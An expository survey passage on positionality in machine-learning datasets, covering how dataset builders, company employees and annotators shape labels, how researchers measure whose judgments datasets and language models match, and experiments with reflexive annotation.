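Face databases could be unusual because gender and race are more contentious than categories such as chairs and dogs. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) therefore studied a wider range of computer-vision datasets in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* They gathered about 500 datasets, then analysed a sample of 114 publications describing 113 datasets, which covered faces, bodies, and tasks such as recognising objects. They recorded which steps the builders had documented, from collecting images to distributing the finished dataset, and examined the language the builders used to describe and justify their work.

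They concluded that builders valued four things and neglected four others:

| What builders valued | What they neglected |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care, meaning slower and more thoughtful work |
| Universality | Attention to a particular task, place or audience |
| Impartiality | Positionality |
| Work on models | Work on data |

When the researchers say that builders favoured impartiality, they mean that builders presented their datasets as neutral and did not acknowledge the positions behind them. The researchers argue that users are more likely to take a dataset for a simple reflection of the world if its paper doesn't mention that someone chose the categories. A content analysis can show that papers omit this information, but testing the effect would require giving users the same dataset with and without an account of the choices and seeing whether they use it differently.

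The other three preferences help explain the silence. A builder who wants a dataset that works everywhere has a reason not to stress that it came from one place. One who must work quickly will not spend long debating categories. And if colleagues admire the model more than the data, the builder will describe the data only briefly in the paper. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna cite evidence that reviewers make it hard to publish papers that are only about datasets, and that courses and textbooks often leave out the subject.

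For this reason, a paper that doesn't mention position doesn't prove that the team never discussed it. They may have argued for weeks about what to count as a woman's face and left the argument out because the conference allowed only eight pages. The study shows what builders considered worth telling readers, but it is weaker evidence of what they believed or did in meetings.

Builders can also reuse categories without examining them. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, took its categories for people from WordNet, an older database of English words. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna describe how critics found slurs and misogynistic terms among these categories. ImageNet's builders then removed some of them. Critics also found slurs in TinyImages, another dataset that used WordNet, and it is no longer online. Linguists have good reason to include insults in a list of English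 nouns, but a builder who reuses that list to label photographs can end up attaching those insults to the people pictured.

Those words could enter ImageNet without anyone on the team holding the views they express, because nobody kept them out. Someone who had been called one of those names might have noticed sooner. A builder's position can therefore affect a dataset through what she doesn't check, which is hard to find in an account of what she did.

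Some builders have since given more attention to collection. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) describes a benchmark of human images that took three years to make and was designed around consent, pay, diversity and transparency. This is the company's account of its own work, but it gives some idea of how long careful collection can take.

### Technology workers and identity

Most of this evidence concerns researchers who publish their datasets. *Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024) instead examines how technology company employees shape identity concepts in computer vision. Even without labeling any images, an employee who writes a product's definition of "woman" may influence far more of them than any annotator.

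Outsiders find these employees very hard to study. Scheuerman's *In the Walled Garden* draws on three studies of the technology industry, with 86 participants in total and more than 400 hours of interviews and observation. Recruiting enough employees for one study took about a year. Many feared breaking their confidentiality agreements, and colleagues told him of internal worries about discussing anything related to identity and AI. Some people who had agreed to an interview withdrew because their company had just become involved in a controversy.

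Those who did take part often did so because they believed in sharing knowledge. They may also have thought harder about identity than their colleagues, so interviews with them could make the industry look more reflective than it is. Even when a company cooperates with research, the results may stay private. Scheuerman did a study for one company on how important people considered identity characteristics in computer vision, but was not allowed to publish it.

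Many employees also knew little about the history of their company's vision products, and companies often did not track how customers used them. For example, an employee may have inherited a product's two gender categories from someone who has left, and may not know how customers use the gender labels. Her position can still affect whether she thinks the categories need changing.

### Data workers who interpret

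For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collected and labelled images using identity concepts, such as demographic categories and items of clothing. Clients often expected these workers to be fast and objective, almost as if they were part of the software. The researchers found that workers instead drew on perspectives from their own positions in both collecting and labelling data.

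In an invented example, a client in Munich asks for photographs to be labelled "formal" or "casual" but doesn't define either term. One photograph shows a man in an agbada, a wide-sleeved robe that many Nigerian men wear to weddings. An annotator in Lagos labels it "formal". An annotator in Manila, who has never seen an agbada, thinks it looks loose and comfortable and labels it "casual". Neither annotator was careless or broke an instruction.

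Every version of the instruction favours somebody's knowledge, including the one that leaves "formal" undefined. If the client had defined it as a suit or an evening dress, both annotators would probably have chosen "casual", though the annotator in Lagos would have known that the label was wrong by her own standards. The annotator in Manila would have needed help if the definition had been "formal by the standards of the person wearing it".

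The researchers report that unintended social biases appeared in the data when clients' instructions did not explicitly address position. They also describe large gaps between what workers understood and what clients expected. But they don't hold workers alone responsible. They describe a "web of positional actors", in which other people's positions also influence the result. In the agbada example, these people would include the client who chose two categories and the reviewer who checks the answers.

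As a remedy they propose "positional (il)legibility", an approach to data work that accepts that people classify from a position. They present it as a response to the failures of "positivist" methods for reducing bias. A positivist, in this sense, assumes that an image has a correct label that a neutral observer could see, and that any departure from it is an error to remove. The brackets indicate that a position can be readable or unreadable to others.

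For the photograph, this suggests asking whose idea of formality the label expresses and whether a user could find out. A builder could store "formal, according to an annotator familiar with Nigerian dress" instead of "formal". That would be excessive for most photographs of business suits, but useful where the client and the annotators are likely to understand the category differently, provided that somebody notices the difference.

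The proposal can't determine which label the client should use. A clothes shop in Lagos and a German office with a dress code may need different labels. If the dataset's builders disclose their position, each client can check whether the dataset fits its purpose.

### Data workers who obey

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang's *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* gives annotators' personal views a much smaller role in biased labels than much research at the time, which treated them as a major cause. Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners. They concluded that the interests and values of people higher up profoundly influenced how annotators interpreted images.

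They explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a meaning so successfully that it seems natural. This power requires people to accept that someone is entitled to set the categories and to overlook that other categories were possible. At an annotation firm, people readily accept the client's authority because the client is paying, and they overlook the alternatives if everyone treats the categories as a technical matter. An annotator who has labelled ten thousand faces "male" or "female" may come to see these as the only options and forget that a client selected them.

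Miceli and Posada found similar obedience at three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. They read the 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 workers, 6 managers and 8 requesters, the people who order the work. They borrow the term *dispositif* from the philosopher Michel Foucault for a network of texts, habits, institutions and objects that makes a particular way of seeing things seem obvious. Foucault's examples include prisons.

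An annotator's instructions define what counts as a hateful comment or a Latino face, and she can select only the labels the interface offers. She can lose the job for disagreeing with the requester. Some tasks pay only a few US cents, often without social protection, and in a poor area she may have no other work. Any one of these constraints would leave her some freedom, but together they make it risky to use her own judgment.

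Miceli and Posada contrast this with the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that many independent people can reach a better answer than one expert. It works only if they are free to disagree. A requester who tells everybody what to think and penalises those who think otherwise has hired a crowd without getting its wisdom. They would counter this by reducing workers' insecurity, giving them a better understanding of what they are making, and limiting surveillance. (They also include a positionality statement, on the grounds that their own backgrounds may have affected the analysis.)

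In *Discipline and Label*, Smart and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about whole countries. Most annotators live in poorer countries, but the social categories in their instructions often come from rich Western ones. Annotators learn to apply those categories to people, and builders then use the labels to train or test models. Smart and colleagues warn that this can fix categories in place while the societies they describe continue to change. The American list of races that puzzled Latin American workers is a clear example of annotators having to learn another country's categories. The larger claim that models then change how people classify one another would need evidence from outside the annotation firms.

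### Whether annotators or clients determine the labels

The two accounts seem to contradict each other, since annotators put their own perspectives into the data in one and have little opportunity to in the other. Some of the difference comes from the tasks. A client can define a dent in a car door fairly precisely, and an annotator's upbringing has little bearing on how they label it. Clothing and ethnicity are more open to interpretation, and Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker deliberately studied such concepts.

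Workers' circumstances also affect how they label data. A Venezuelan platform worker who may lose her income has a stronger reason to suppress her own interpretation than a freelancer with several clients. Miceli and Posada's results are good evidence about dependent workers in Latin America, but they don't show how much freedom a doctor has when she labels X-rays for a hospital, since she has professional authority and another job.

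Some of the influence is also hard to detect through interviews. An annotator may honestly say that she followed the instructions, but if the client asked for "formal" clothes, she applied her own idea of formality without noticing. A label can therefore reflect both the client's instructions and the annotator's position. Even when she tries to guess what the client wants, she relies on what she knows about people like the client, which also depends on her position.

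Researchers can wrongly attribute a label to an annotator's background. If an annotator in Manila labels an agbada as casual, a researcher may assume that her background explains the choice, when she was tired and pressed the first button. One surprising label isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The researcher would need to check whether other annotators from Manila chose "casual" more often than annotators from elsewhere.

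In one case from Miceli and colleagues' own fieldwork, the team in Buenos Aires invented the vehicle categories itself, which supports the more interpretive view. The annotators could do this because the client had not used all of his authority. He could have sent them a list of categories instead.

To compare the effect of instructions with the effect of annotators' country, a dataset builder could write two versions of the instructions, recruit annotators in two countries, and randomly assign half of the annotators in each country to each version. If the labels differed more between versions than between countries, the instructions would have had the larger effect on that task. The builder should also check whether the difference between countries depends on the instructions, since vague instructions would probably produce a larger difference than detailed ones.

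None of these fieldwork studies did this or counted how many labels depended on the annotator's judgment. The experiments on offensive language offer only a rough comparison. Telling annotators about a tweet's dialect changed their labels noticeably, while labels from Goyal and colleagues' annotator pools differed very little overall. This fits the view that instructions strongly affect labels, but the experiments used different texts and questions, and the pools disagreed strongly about particular comments.

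Most likely, clients determine which labels are possible, and annotators decide many of the cases the instructions leave open. When face images are labelled by gender, for example, a client's choice of two categories affects every non-binary person in the dataset, while an annotator's expectations affect whether a woman with a shaved head is labelled "male". Clients have more control overall because they can tighten the instructions, reject an annotator's label or discard the image, and annotators have no such power over clients.

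A dataset builder who wants more varied judgments will achieve little by recruiting annotators from ten countries if she then scores them all against an answer key from one country. She would also have to let annotators report that a category doesn't fit, and pay them even when they disagree with her.

### Why builders who accept subjectivity still neglect annotator diversity

For *A Hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) surveyed 44 machine-learning practitioners and interviewed 16. Practitioners could describe in some detail why the diversity of annotators might matter, but they seldom planned their datasets to account for it. A belief that labels are objective therefore does not seem to explain why they overlooked annotators' backgrounds.

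This is partly because practitioners often could not see how annotators were hired and did not know how to turn diversity into a project requirement. Kapania and colleagues also blame a lasting attachment to neutrality and objectivity. A builder who believes that hate speech is subjective may still need a single label for each example by a deadline, and the training software will accept those labels with no record of who disagreed.

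Contracts can prevent dataset builders from learning basic facts about their annotators. At one large technology company, colleagues of Scheuerman asked data teams and lawyers how he could speak to the company's contracted annotators. They learned that the contracts prohibited contacting individual workers or collecting information about them, including their race and gender, and that changing this would require renegotiation. Such a rule may protect workers' privacy, but it also prevents employees from checking whether the annotators of a dataset about women included any women.

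*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) traces crowd work back to factory piecework, in which one worker could replace another, and argues that platforms often present annotators to dataset builders as similarly interchangeable. Requesters usually select annotators by measures of quality and give little attention to their social background or experience.

A quality test can also narrow the panel unintentionally. Suppose a builder writes ten test questions about whether comments are insulting, answers them herself, and hires everyone who matches at least nine of her answers. People from a community that reads three of the comments differently will match at most seven and fail. The builder will believe she has hired careful workers, and she may be right, but she has also selected people who read insults as she does. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) criticises requesters for relying on improvised qualification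 tasks that don't respect workers' expertise, and for holding naive or unexamined ideas about who the workers are and what they can do.

A user-experience researcher at a large technology company told Scheuerman that "the incentive structure is just to create products and ship it". She was explaining why employees had little reason to help outside researchers, but the same incentive works against a dataset builder who wants another month to recruit a diverse panel of annotators. If the panel produces more disagreement, as the builder might hope, the dataset will also look worse to a manager who measures quality by agreement.

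Some of the hesitation is reasonable. Demographics predict individual labels poorly for many tasks, and large panels are expensive. The goal of recruiting "diverse annotators" also leaves open whom to hire. Even for hate speech, a builder has to decide whether she needs people of a certain ethnicity, people who have received such abuse, or people who know the slang, and each choice produces a different panel.

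Many dataset builders aren't in a position to choose their annotators carefully. A builder who can't find out who her annotators are can't tell whether their backgrounds matter for her task. She could first run a small pilot in which people with relevant and different experience label the same hundred items and say which categories don't fit. She could then change the categories if they disagree, or avoid the cost of a larger panel if they agree.

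Even builders who want a fairer dataset may not have the authority to build one. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 dataset builders. They found difficulties and trade-offs at every stage of a dataset's life, some caused by conditions outside the team, and they call for changes to the wider system as well as to individual practice. An engineer can rewrite her instructions, but only her employer can change the annotators' contract, and only the client can decide that the model doesn't need information about gender.

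## Whether datasets and models have a position, and how it is measured

People who use a finished dataset can rarely question its builders or annotators. But they can ask other people to label some of the same items and see whose answers match the dataset's labels. Several researchers have used such comparisons to argue that a dataset, or a model trained on it, has a position of its own.

Cambo and Gergle introduced the term "model positionality" for a model's social and cultural position relative to the data scientist who builds it, the annotators who label its training data and the people who use it. This position depends partly on where people use the model. A toxicity filter trained on Wikipedia editors' arguments might suit Wikipedia but delete friendly insults from a gaming forum.

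They were reluctant to measure this position by demographic group, partly because members of a group often disagree. They also cite earlier research in which some classifiers trained only on women's labels matched men's labels better. A learning method may pick up one group's habits more easily, for example if its members react to particular words while others judge what a comment implies. A model trained on labels from a balanced panel of annotators may therefore still match one group's labels better than another's.

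### Annotator fingerprinting

Cambo and Gergle tried their alternative on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Crowd workers had rated about 160,000 comments from −2 ("very toxic") to 2 ("very healthy contribution"), with ten ratings per comment. Agreement was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45). The average comment had 5.6 male and 3.0 female raters, so men could often outvote women.

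Most of the 3,591 annotators had few comments in common, which made it hard to compare them directly. Annotator fingerprinting compares how they labelled similar comments instead:

1. A topic model finds 13 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, and describes each comment as a mixture of them.
2. For each annotator, the software gathers the comments that she gave each label and combines their topic mixtures. This produces a table with 13 rows for the topics and five columns for the labels.
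3. The software turns the table into a list of 65 numbers and compares it with other annotators' lists by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists have similar proportions.

The list describes how the annotator labels comments, so someone who rates most comments full of swearing "very toxic" will have a different list from someone who rates them neutral. The method assumes that people in similar positions give similar labels to similar comments.

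However, a topic reflects which words a comment contains, not what the writer uses them to say. A comment attacking Muslims and one defending them may have nearly the same topics. If one annotator calls the attack toxic and the defence healthy, and another gives the opposite labels, their fingerprints could be almost identical.

### Position mining

Position mining means searching the fingerprints for groups of annotators who label alike. Cambo and Gergle used a clustering method that finds dense groups and leaves out annotators who don't fit any of them. It found two main clusters, of 1,730 and 900 annotators, and left about 960 outside them.

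They checked the clusters with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when people resemble their own group more than the nearest other group. The clusters scored 0.37, while no demographic grouping reached 0.02. This comparison favours the clusters, because the software built them from the fingerprints and could leave out people who were hard to place. Still, the near-zero demographic scores suggest that men, for instance, labelled hardly any more like one another than like women.

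Cambo and Gergle suggest that the larger cluster put civility first, while the smaller one tolerated rudeness for the sake of a better article. In one comment, an editor arguing about acupuncture told another to shut up and called them a racist. The larger cluster rated the comment "very toxic" and the smaller one rated it healthy.

The evidence for this interpretation is thin. They counted words from 210 categories in the comments that each annotator had called toxic, and compared the counts between clusters. The 25 largest differences included swearing and ridicule, but also toys, driving and children. Differences in so many unrelated categories could arise because members of one cluster had labelled more comments, or were stricter about everything.

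Cambo also labelled 97 comments, ranging from ones the clusters agreed on to ones that divided them, to see where his own labels would place him. He expected to be near the middle of the larger cluster, but was close to its border with the smaller one. He then remembered comments in which an editor had repeated someone else's swearing to complain about it. It was hard to tell who was being toxic without the rest of the conversation, a weakness in the task that he found by labelling comments by hand. His exact location means little, since his 97 comments were more divisive than those the crowd workers usually rated.

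Models can have fingerprints too. Cambo and Gergle trained simple classifiers on word counts, and those trained on one cluster's labels usually had fingerprints near that cluster. For classifiers trained on everyone's labels, changing one setting, which controls how closely a model fits its training data, could move the fingerprint from one cluster towards the other. A data scientist can therefore change whose judgments a model matches while keeping the same labels.

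The classifiers that best predicted the most common label were in a part of the map with few annotators. Cambo and Gergle suspect that aggregation produced a perspective that hardly anyone held, but they are cautious because the map reduces many dimensions to two, which can create misleading patterns.

### How NLPositionality works

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to datasets and returned to demographic groups. The researchers took 300 items each from the datasets Social Chemistry, which rates the acceptability of everyday actions, and Dynahate, which labels statements as hateful or not. They chose difficult items, namely actions on which they expected the public to be split and statements from the Dynahate rounds with subtler hate.

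They then put the items on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take tests to learn something about themselves. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had provided 16,299 labels, 11,294 for acceptability and 5,005 for hate speech. The researchers averaged each demographic group's answers to each item, then correlated those averages with the dataset's labels and with the outputs of several models.

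An invented example shows the calculation. The scale runs from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good).

| Action | Dataset | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's messages | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Skipping a cousin's wedding | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Charging a friend interest on a loan | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Moving away from ageing parents | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
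| Telling a friend that her cooking is bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dataset's values and Group A's both average 0. Multiplying the two values for each action and adding the products gives 2.25. Dividing that by 2.5, the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares, gives a correlation of 0.9. The correlation for Group B is 0.5, so the dataset "aligns" better with Group A.

Group C's ratings have a perfect correlation of 1 with the dataset's, although its members rate every action a full point lower. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together and is unaffected by how strict they are. Group C's members would find a filter based on this dataset much too lenient.

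The table below gives some of the correlations, with the number of labels from each group. The researchers asked only volunteers in the United States about ethnicity.

| Volunteers | Labels, Social Chemistry | Correlation | Labels, Dynahate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 3,622 | 0.70 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 1,020 | 0.46 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 1,831 | 0.69 |
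| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 287 | 0.56 |
| Women | 4,368 | 0.74 | 2,357 | 0.63 |
| Men | 4,082 | 0.73 | 1,798 | 0.65 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and least with non-binary people and non-native English speakers. The results for individual models fit this pattern less consistently. Scores from Perspective, a toxicity detector, correlated less with white volunteers' ratings (0.29) than with those of any other ethnic group. GPT-4's hate-speech labels correlated about equally with the ratings of white (0.38) and Black (0.37) volunteers.

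### What the correlations can and can't show

The size of a group affects its correlation. On Social Chemistry, white volunteers gave about ten labels per item, while Black volunteers gave one or two. Averages of so few labels are noisy, which lowers the correlation. The same thing probably happened with the smaller groups in POPQUORN.

A standard correction uses the agreement within each group to estimate what the correlation would be with unlimited raters. Applied roughly to Santy and colleagues' figures for Social Chemistry, it gives about 0.76 for both white and Black volunteers, so the racial gap disappears. The gap between native English speakers and others shrinks but remains, at 0.77 against 0.68. The evidence that these datasets fit some groups better is therefore much stronger for language than for race.

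The language gap may arise because volunteers who learned English later hold different values, which would be a difference in position in the usual sense. It may instead arise because they miss slang and sarcasm, which is mostly a difference in reading skill.

The volunteers were also self-selected. They had internet access and an interest in questions such as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?", the title of the acceptability test. After each answer, the site showed them how an AI system and other people from their country had responded, which may have influenced their later answers. Group averages also hide differences between individuals, so using them to predict one member's views would be another case of the ecological fallacy.

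Santy and colleagues also observe that datasets tend to align with the groups that labelled them, and infer that annotators' backgrounds contribute to a dataset's position. Their results only partly support that inference. Most of the annotators of both datasets were women, but the correlations for men and women were almost the same, with men's slightly higher for Dynahate. Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly in their thirties, yet volunteers in their twenties had a higher correlation (0.74) than those in their thirties (0.66).

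A close match between a group's judgments and a dataset's labels does not show that the group caused the labels. Mushroom experts will agree with an accurate dataset of labelled mushrooms more than other people do, whoever labelled it. On a question of values, such as what counts as hate speech, middle-aged Kenyan annotators who carefully follow the dataset builder's definition could produce labels that young Americans accept.

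### Whether "position" means more than agreement

Positionality includes a person's experience, and a dataset has no experience. It also can't achieve a standpoint in Harding's sense, because it can't reflect on its situation. Saying that a dataset has a position therefore extends the meaning of the word, which needs some justification.

Santy and colleagues measure position by correlation, so in practice a dataset's position is its pattern of agreement. They acknowledge that demographics may be a poor substitute for attitudes and beliefs, and that they assume positionality can be quantified. Cambo and Gergle also count a model's history and its relation to the people it affects as part of its position, but their fingerprints capture only its labelling behaviour. Arzberger and colleagues complain that researchers usually infer annotators' positions from behaviour or fixed categories instead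 of asking annotators about them.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, defend applying the term "positionality" to language models. They argue that "bias" implies deviation from a standard, and that many uses of language models have no agreed standard. Their example is a website that requires real names. Calling its software biased leaves open what counts as a real name and who decides. They think it is clearer to say that the website takes a position on real names, which people can then dispute.

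They base their argument on how people treat a model, without claiming that the model is a person or that anyone can hold it responsible for what it produces. Users read a chatbot's answer as if someone were speaking, and often trust it more than they should, partly because it sounds neutral. Asking where the answer comes from is a way to question that trust.

Murray-Rust and colleagues dispute the view that a language model represents everyone because its training text includes so many people's perspectives. They argue that particular companies selected the text, particular raters judged the answers, and someone wrote the instructions for the finished product. Each of these choices can change the model's answers, as can the conversation itself.

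They distinguish between the position of a model's creators, the behaviour the creators intend and what the model actually does. These can differ. For example, the builders of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, meant to filter out harmful material, but their filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. Comparing labels with volunteers' answers can reveal only the actual behaviour, not whether the builders wanted that result, overlooked it or inherited it from someone else's data.

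Murray-Rust and colleagues also ask whether it is right to apply a concept developed by and for marginalised people to corporate products. They answer that standpoint theorists used the concept to explain why people believe some speakers too little, and that it can also explain why people believe a machine too much. This is a reasonable defence of using the word to ask questions. It gives less support for saying that a dataset "is Western" because of a correlation, when a builder could just report the correlation.

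### Whose judgments language models match

Researchers and companies now use language models to label data, so a model's pattern of agreement with different groups of people can carry over directly into new datasets. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested three models from 2024 on the hate-speech items from NLPositionality and on three other sets of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness ratings. They compared each model's labels with those of individual annotators, which avoids the problem that averages are more reliable for larger groups.

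On the NLPositionality items, all three models matched white, male and college-educated annotators less often than others, roughly the opposite of what Santy and colleagues concluded about models in general. On POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, they tended to match white annotators more often. Within a dataset, the three models mostly matched the same groups more often, but those groups changed between datasets, which suggests that the items and annotators affected the results more than any fixed tendency in the models.

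The differences were small, with estimated probabilities of a match ranging from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 would mean that the group made no difference. By far the best predictor of whether a model would match any one annotator was how much the human annotators disagreed about the item. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers need not worry much about under-representing particular groups when they use models as annotators. That conclusion goes a little far for a study of four English datasets, especially one that combined all non-white annotators into one category. The combined category could hide a difference if a model matched Asian annotators more often and Black annotators less often.

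Other tests give mixed results. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025) reports that models' judgments of sexism agreed more with women's than with men's, but did not consistently agree more with any age group. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) finds that models' judgments of these norms most closely matched those of people under 40 and from affluent backgrounds, and that models agreed with one another more than people did. Five models may therefore give less varied judgments than five annotators would.

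*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) profiles small language models by their uncertainty when they choose a label that no human annotator chose. It then compares these profiles with similar profiles of annotators from around the world. For all four models, and whichever of three other datasets the model's profile came from, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar group and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the most similar. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' training text under-represents African perspectives.

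The numbers are too weak to support much of an explanation. About 22% of the African men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, when 25% would be expected if group made no difference. With 169 African men, the shortfall is about five or six people, which could easily be chance. The consistency across models adds little evidence, because every comparison used the same annotators. And when the researchers built the profiles from the dataset that these annotators had labelled, the most and least similar groups changed from model to model.

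### Predicting a group without belonging to it

A builder can also ask a model to predict how a group would judge an item. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 members of the relevant gender group had said whether they personally found it toxic. Models and other people then estimated what percentage of the group would find it toxic.

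A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels, and more accurate than one woman's estimate of what women in general would say. One woman's label is a rough estimate of the group's view because it can only be yes or no. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's label has an average squared error of 0.24 as an estimate of that percentage, and averaging four women's labels reduces the error to 0.06. A model that is always wrong by 25 percentage points has a squared error of just over 0.06, so it is about as accurate as the four women's average. Averaging 40 women's labels reduces the error to 0.006, but asking the same model 40 times does not reduce its error.

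Amin and colleagues don't claim that the models have lived experience. A pollster can predict how farmers will vote without being a farmer, and a model can likewise predict women's average judgment without sharing their position. The researchers still recommend human annotators for small or very specific groups, and when it matters that the people affected take part.

Predicting how individual annotators will label is harder. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of particular annotators and asked them to label hate speech as those annotators would. The models used only some of the demographic details, and their labels tended towards an aggregate view. A dataset builder who replaced a varied panel of annotators with such personas could lose much of the disagreement she wanted to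 record.

### Summaries of people's lives

Summarizing a text leaves more room for judgment than choosing from a few labels, because the summarizer decides what to include and how to put it. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, studied these choices using 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. Social scientists who interpret such interviews often say how their own backgrounds may have affected their reading. Because a model has no background to describe, Subbiah and colleagues propose publishing a "positionality portrait", a set of measurements of how its summaries treat different groups.

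Three small open models wrote five summaries of each interview and listed the person's core values. Software then compared each summary with the interview for wording, meaning and emotional tone. The summaries made white men's stories more positive than those of some other groups, and increased the competence portrayed in their stories more than in any other group's. Overlap in wording was similar for all groups.

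Comparisons between groups are hard to interpret because the interviewees had lived different lives. The researchers therefore also told the models each person's race and gender and checked whether the list of values changed. Because the interview stayed the same, a consistent change must come from the added information. With this information, one model listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women, and all three listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men.

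With three models, four groups and 20 values, some changes will look statistically significant by chance. The result for Black men is more convincing because it appeared in all three models. But it shows what happens when a model is given someone's race and gender, and a researcher could leave those out.

Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's stories, in 21% of ratings for two of the models and 8% for the third. They noticed more gender stereotypes about men than about women. Their ratings did not always match the software's results. The software measured the most added warmth in summaries of Black men's stories, but the researchers thought two of the three models wrote more warmly about white interviewees.

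Individual mistakes are easier to judge than the averages. One Black interviewee described growing up with little positive contact with white people, which became "hatred for white people" in a summary. Other summaries left out a brother's death and a woman's account of childhood sexual abuse. A psychologist who read only the summaries would draw wrong conclusions about these people, whatever the average difference between groups.

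Subbiah and colleagues say many of the measured effects are small and some models may still be good enough to use, but they advise against using these models to compare experiences across racial groups or to study men's emotions in these interviews. Another researcher would need to make a new portrait for her own model and data, and read enough of the interviews herself to know what the summaries left out.

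## Reflexivity as a practice during labelling and dataset building

Someone who examines their position while labelling or building a dataset can still change a label, rewrite a category or ask for help. Researchers who infer positions from the finished labels can warn people about the dataset, but by then its builders have usually paid the annotators and moved on.

### Annotators who explain their position

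In Arzberger and colleagues' version of this practice, "reflexive annotating", annotators label an item and also say how their own position shaped the judgment. The researchers adapted the Social Identity Map, an exercise Jacobson and Mustafa published in 2019 for qualitative researchers, and tried it with 30 crowdworkers on Prolific.

The task had three tiers:

1. Workers named their ethnicity, gender and ability (whether they had a disability).
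2. They noted how each of these had helped or harmed them, for example in education or at work.
3. They rated the fairness of two short texts. They then reread each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with one or more parts of their identity, and briefly explained the connection. The interface offered eleven tags, such as class, religion and native language, and workers could add others.

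The researchers deliberately filled two texts with cues about fairness. One was a job vacancy for an assistant to the managers of a technology company. It required native English and "impeccable grooming", and encouraged women to apply because they were supposedly good at multitasking. The other text advertised luxury skincare.

Workers took 32 minutes on average, with a range of 10 to 67, and earned £9.00 an hour. Five of them later gave one-hour interviews.

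The identities that workers considered relevant changed with the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job vacancy's description of a male-dominated team, and her ethnicity when she objected to the advertisement's suggestion that darker skin was inferior. A recruitment form would have recorded her gender and ethnicity, but not which one she connected with each text. Still, the tags may partly reflect what each text was about.

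The advertisement printed in the paper doesn't mention skin colour. Workers quoted phrases that aren't in it, including a promise of "flawless fairness", so they seem to have seen a different version. This makes their reactions harder to check.

Some workers changed their minds. Another Black woman called the vacancy "very fair", then noticed that requiring native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. She had given her rating before she reflected, so only her comment shows that she reconsidered.

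The same woman wrote that an advertisement for luxury products might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but tagged this comment with her gender. She had also mentioned that beauty standards put more pressure on women, so the tag fitted part of her reasoning. Anyone who analysed only the tags would miss her point about money.

Written reasons could be unclear too. One worker highlighted a passage about women in the vacancy without saying whether she approved of it. She said in her interview that she had thought her approval was obvious.

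### What reflection costs annotators

Some workers found reflecting on their lives upsetting. A man of white and Black Caribbean descent said that remembering his childhood could be emotional. A white woman felt guilty thinking about the advantages her skin colour had given her. Another woman was uncomfortable about sharing personal details until she was assured that Prolific would not pass them on.

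Others wrote very little. One man explained a tag with one word, "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as strategic withdrawal, meaning workers chose not to put more thought or emotion into the task. This is plausible, but a worker who was bored or misunderstood the question could have written the same thing.

The method is also slow. At £9.00 an hour, 32 minutes costs £4.80, or £2.40 per text. The cost per text would fall in a longer session because workers complete the first two tiers only once, but the third tier would still take much longer than clicking on a label. The researchers suggest reserving reflexive annotating for high-stakes or morally complicated items.

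### What the study leaves open

The study had no comparison group. All the workers thought about their ethnicity, gender and ability before they saw the texts. They were then instructed to attach an identity to each passage, with no obvious way to answer that their identity made no difference. Their comments therefore can't show how often identity would have affected their judgment without the prompts.

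Arzberger and colleagues did not train a model on the answers either. Reflection might improve labels, or it might only lead people to mention their identity when explaining judgments they would have made anyway. The woman who noticed the problem with "native English" might also have noticed it by rereading the job vacancy.

A better test would randomly assign workers to three groups. One would only rate the texts, another would also explain its ratings, and a third would do the full reflexive task. People whom the vacancy might exclude could list its problems, and researchers could then count how many each group found. If the third group found more than the second, thinking about identity would have helped in some way other than slowing people down.

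The 30 workers show that some annotators can connect a judgment to a particular experience, but it is unclear how common this is, especially outside a mostly English-speaking group.

### Data statements and datasheets

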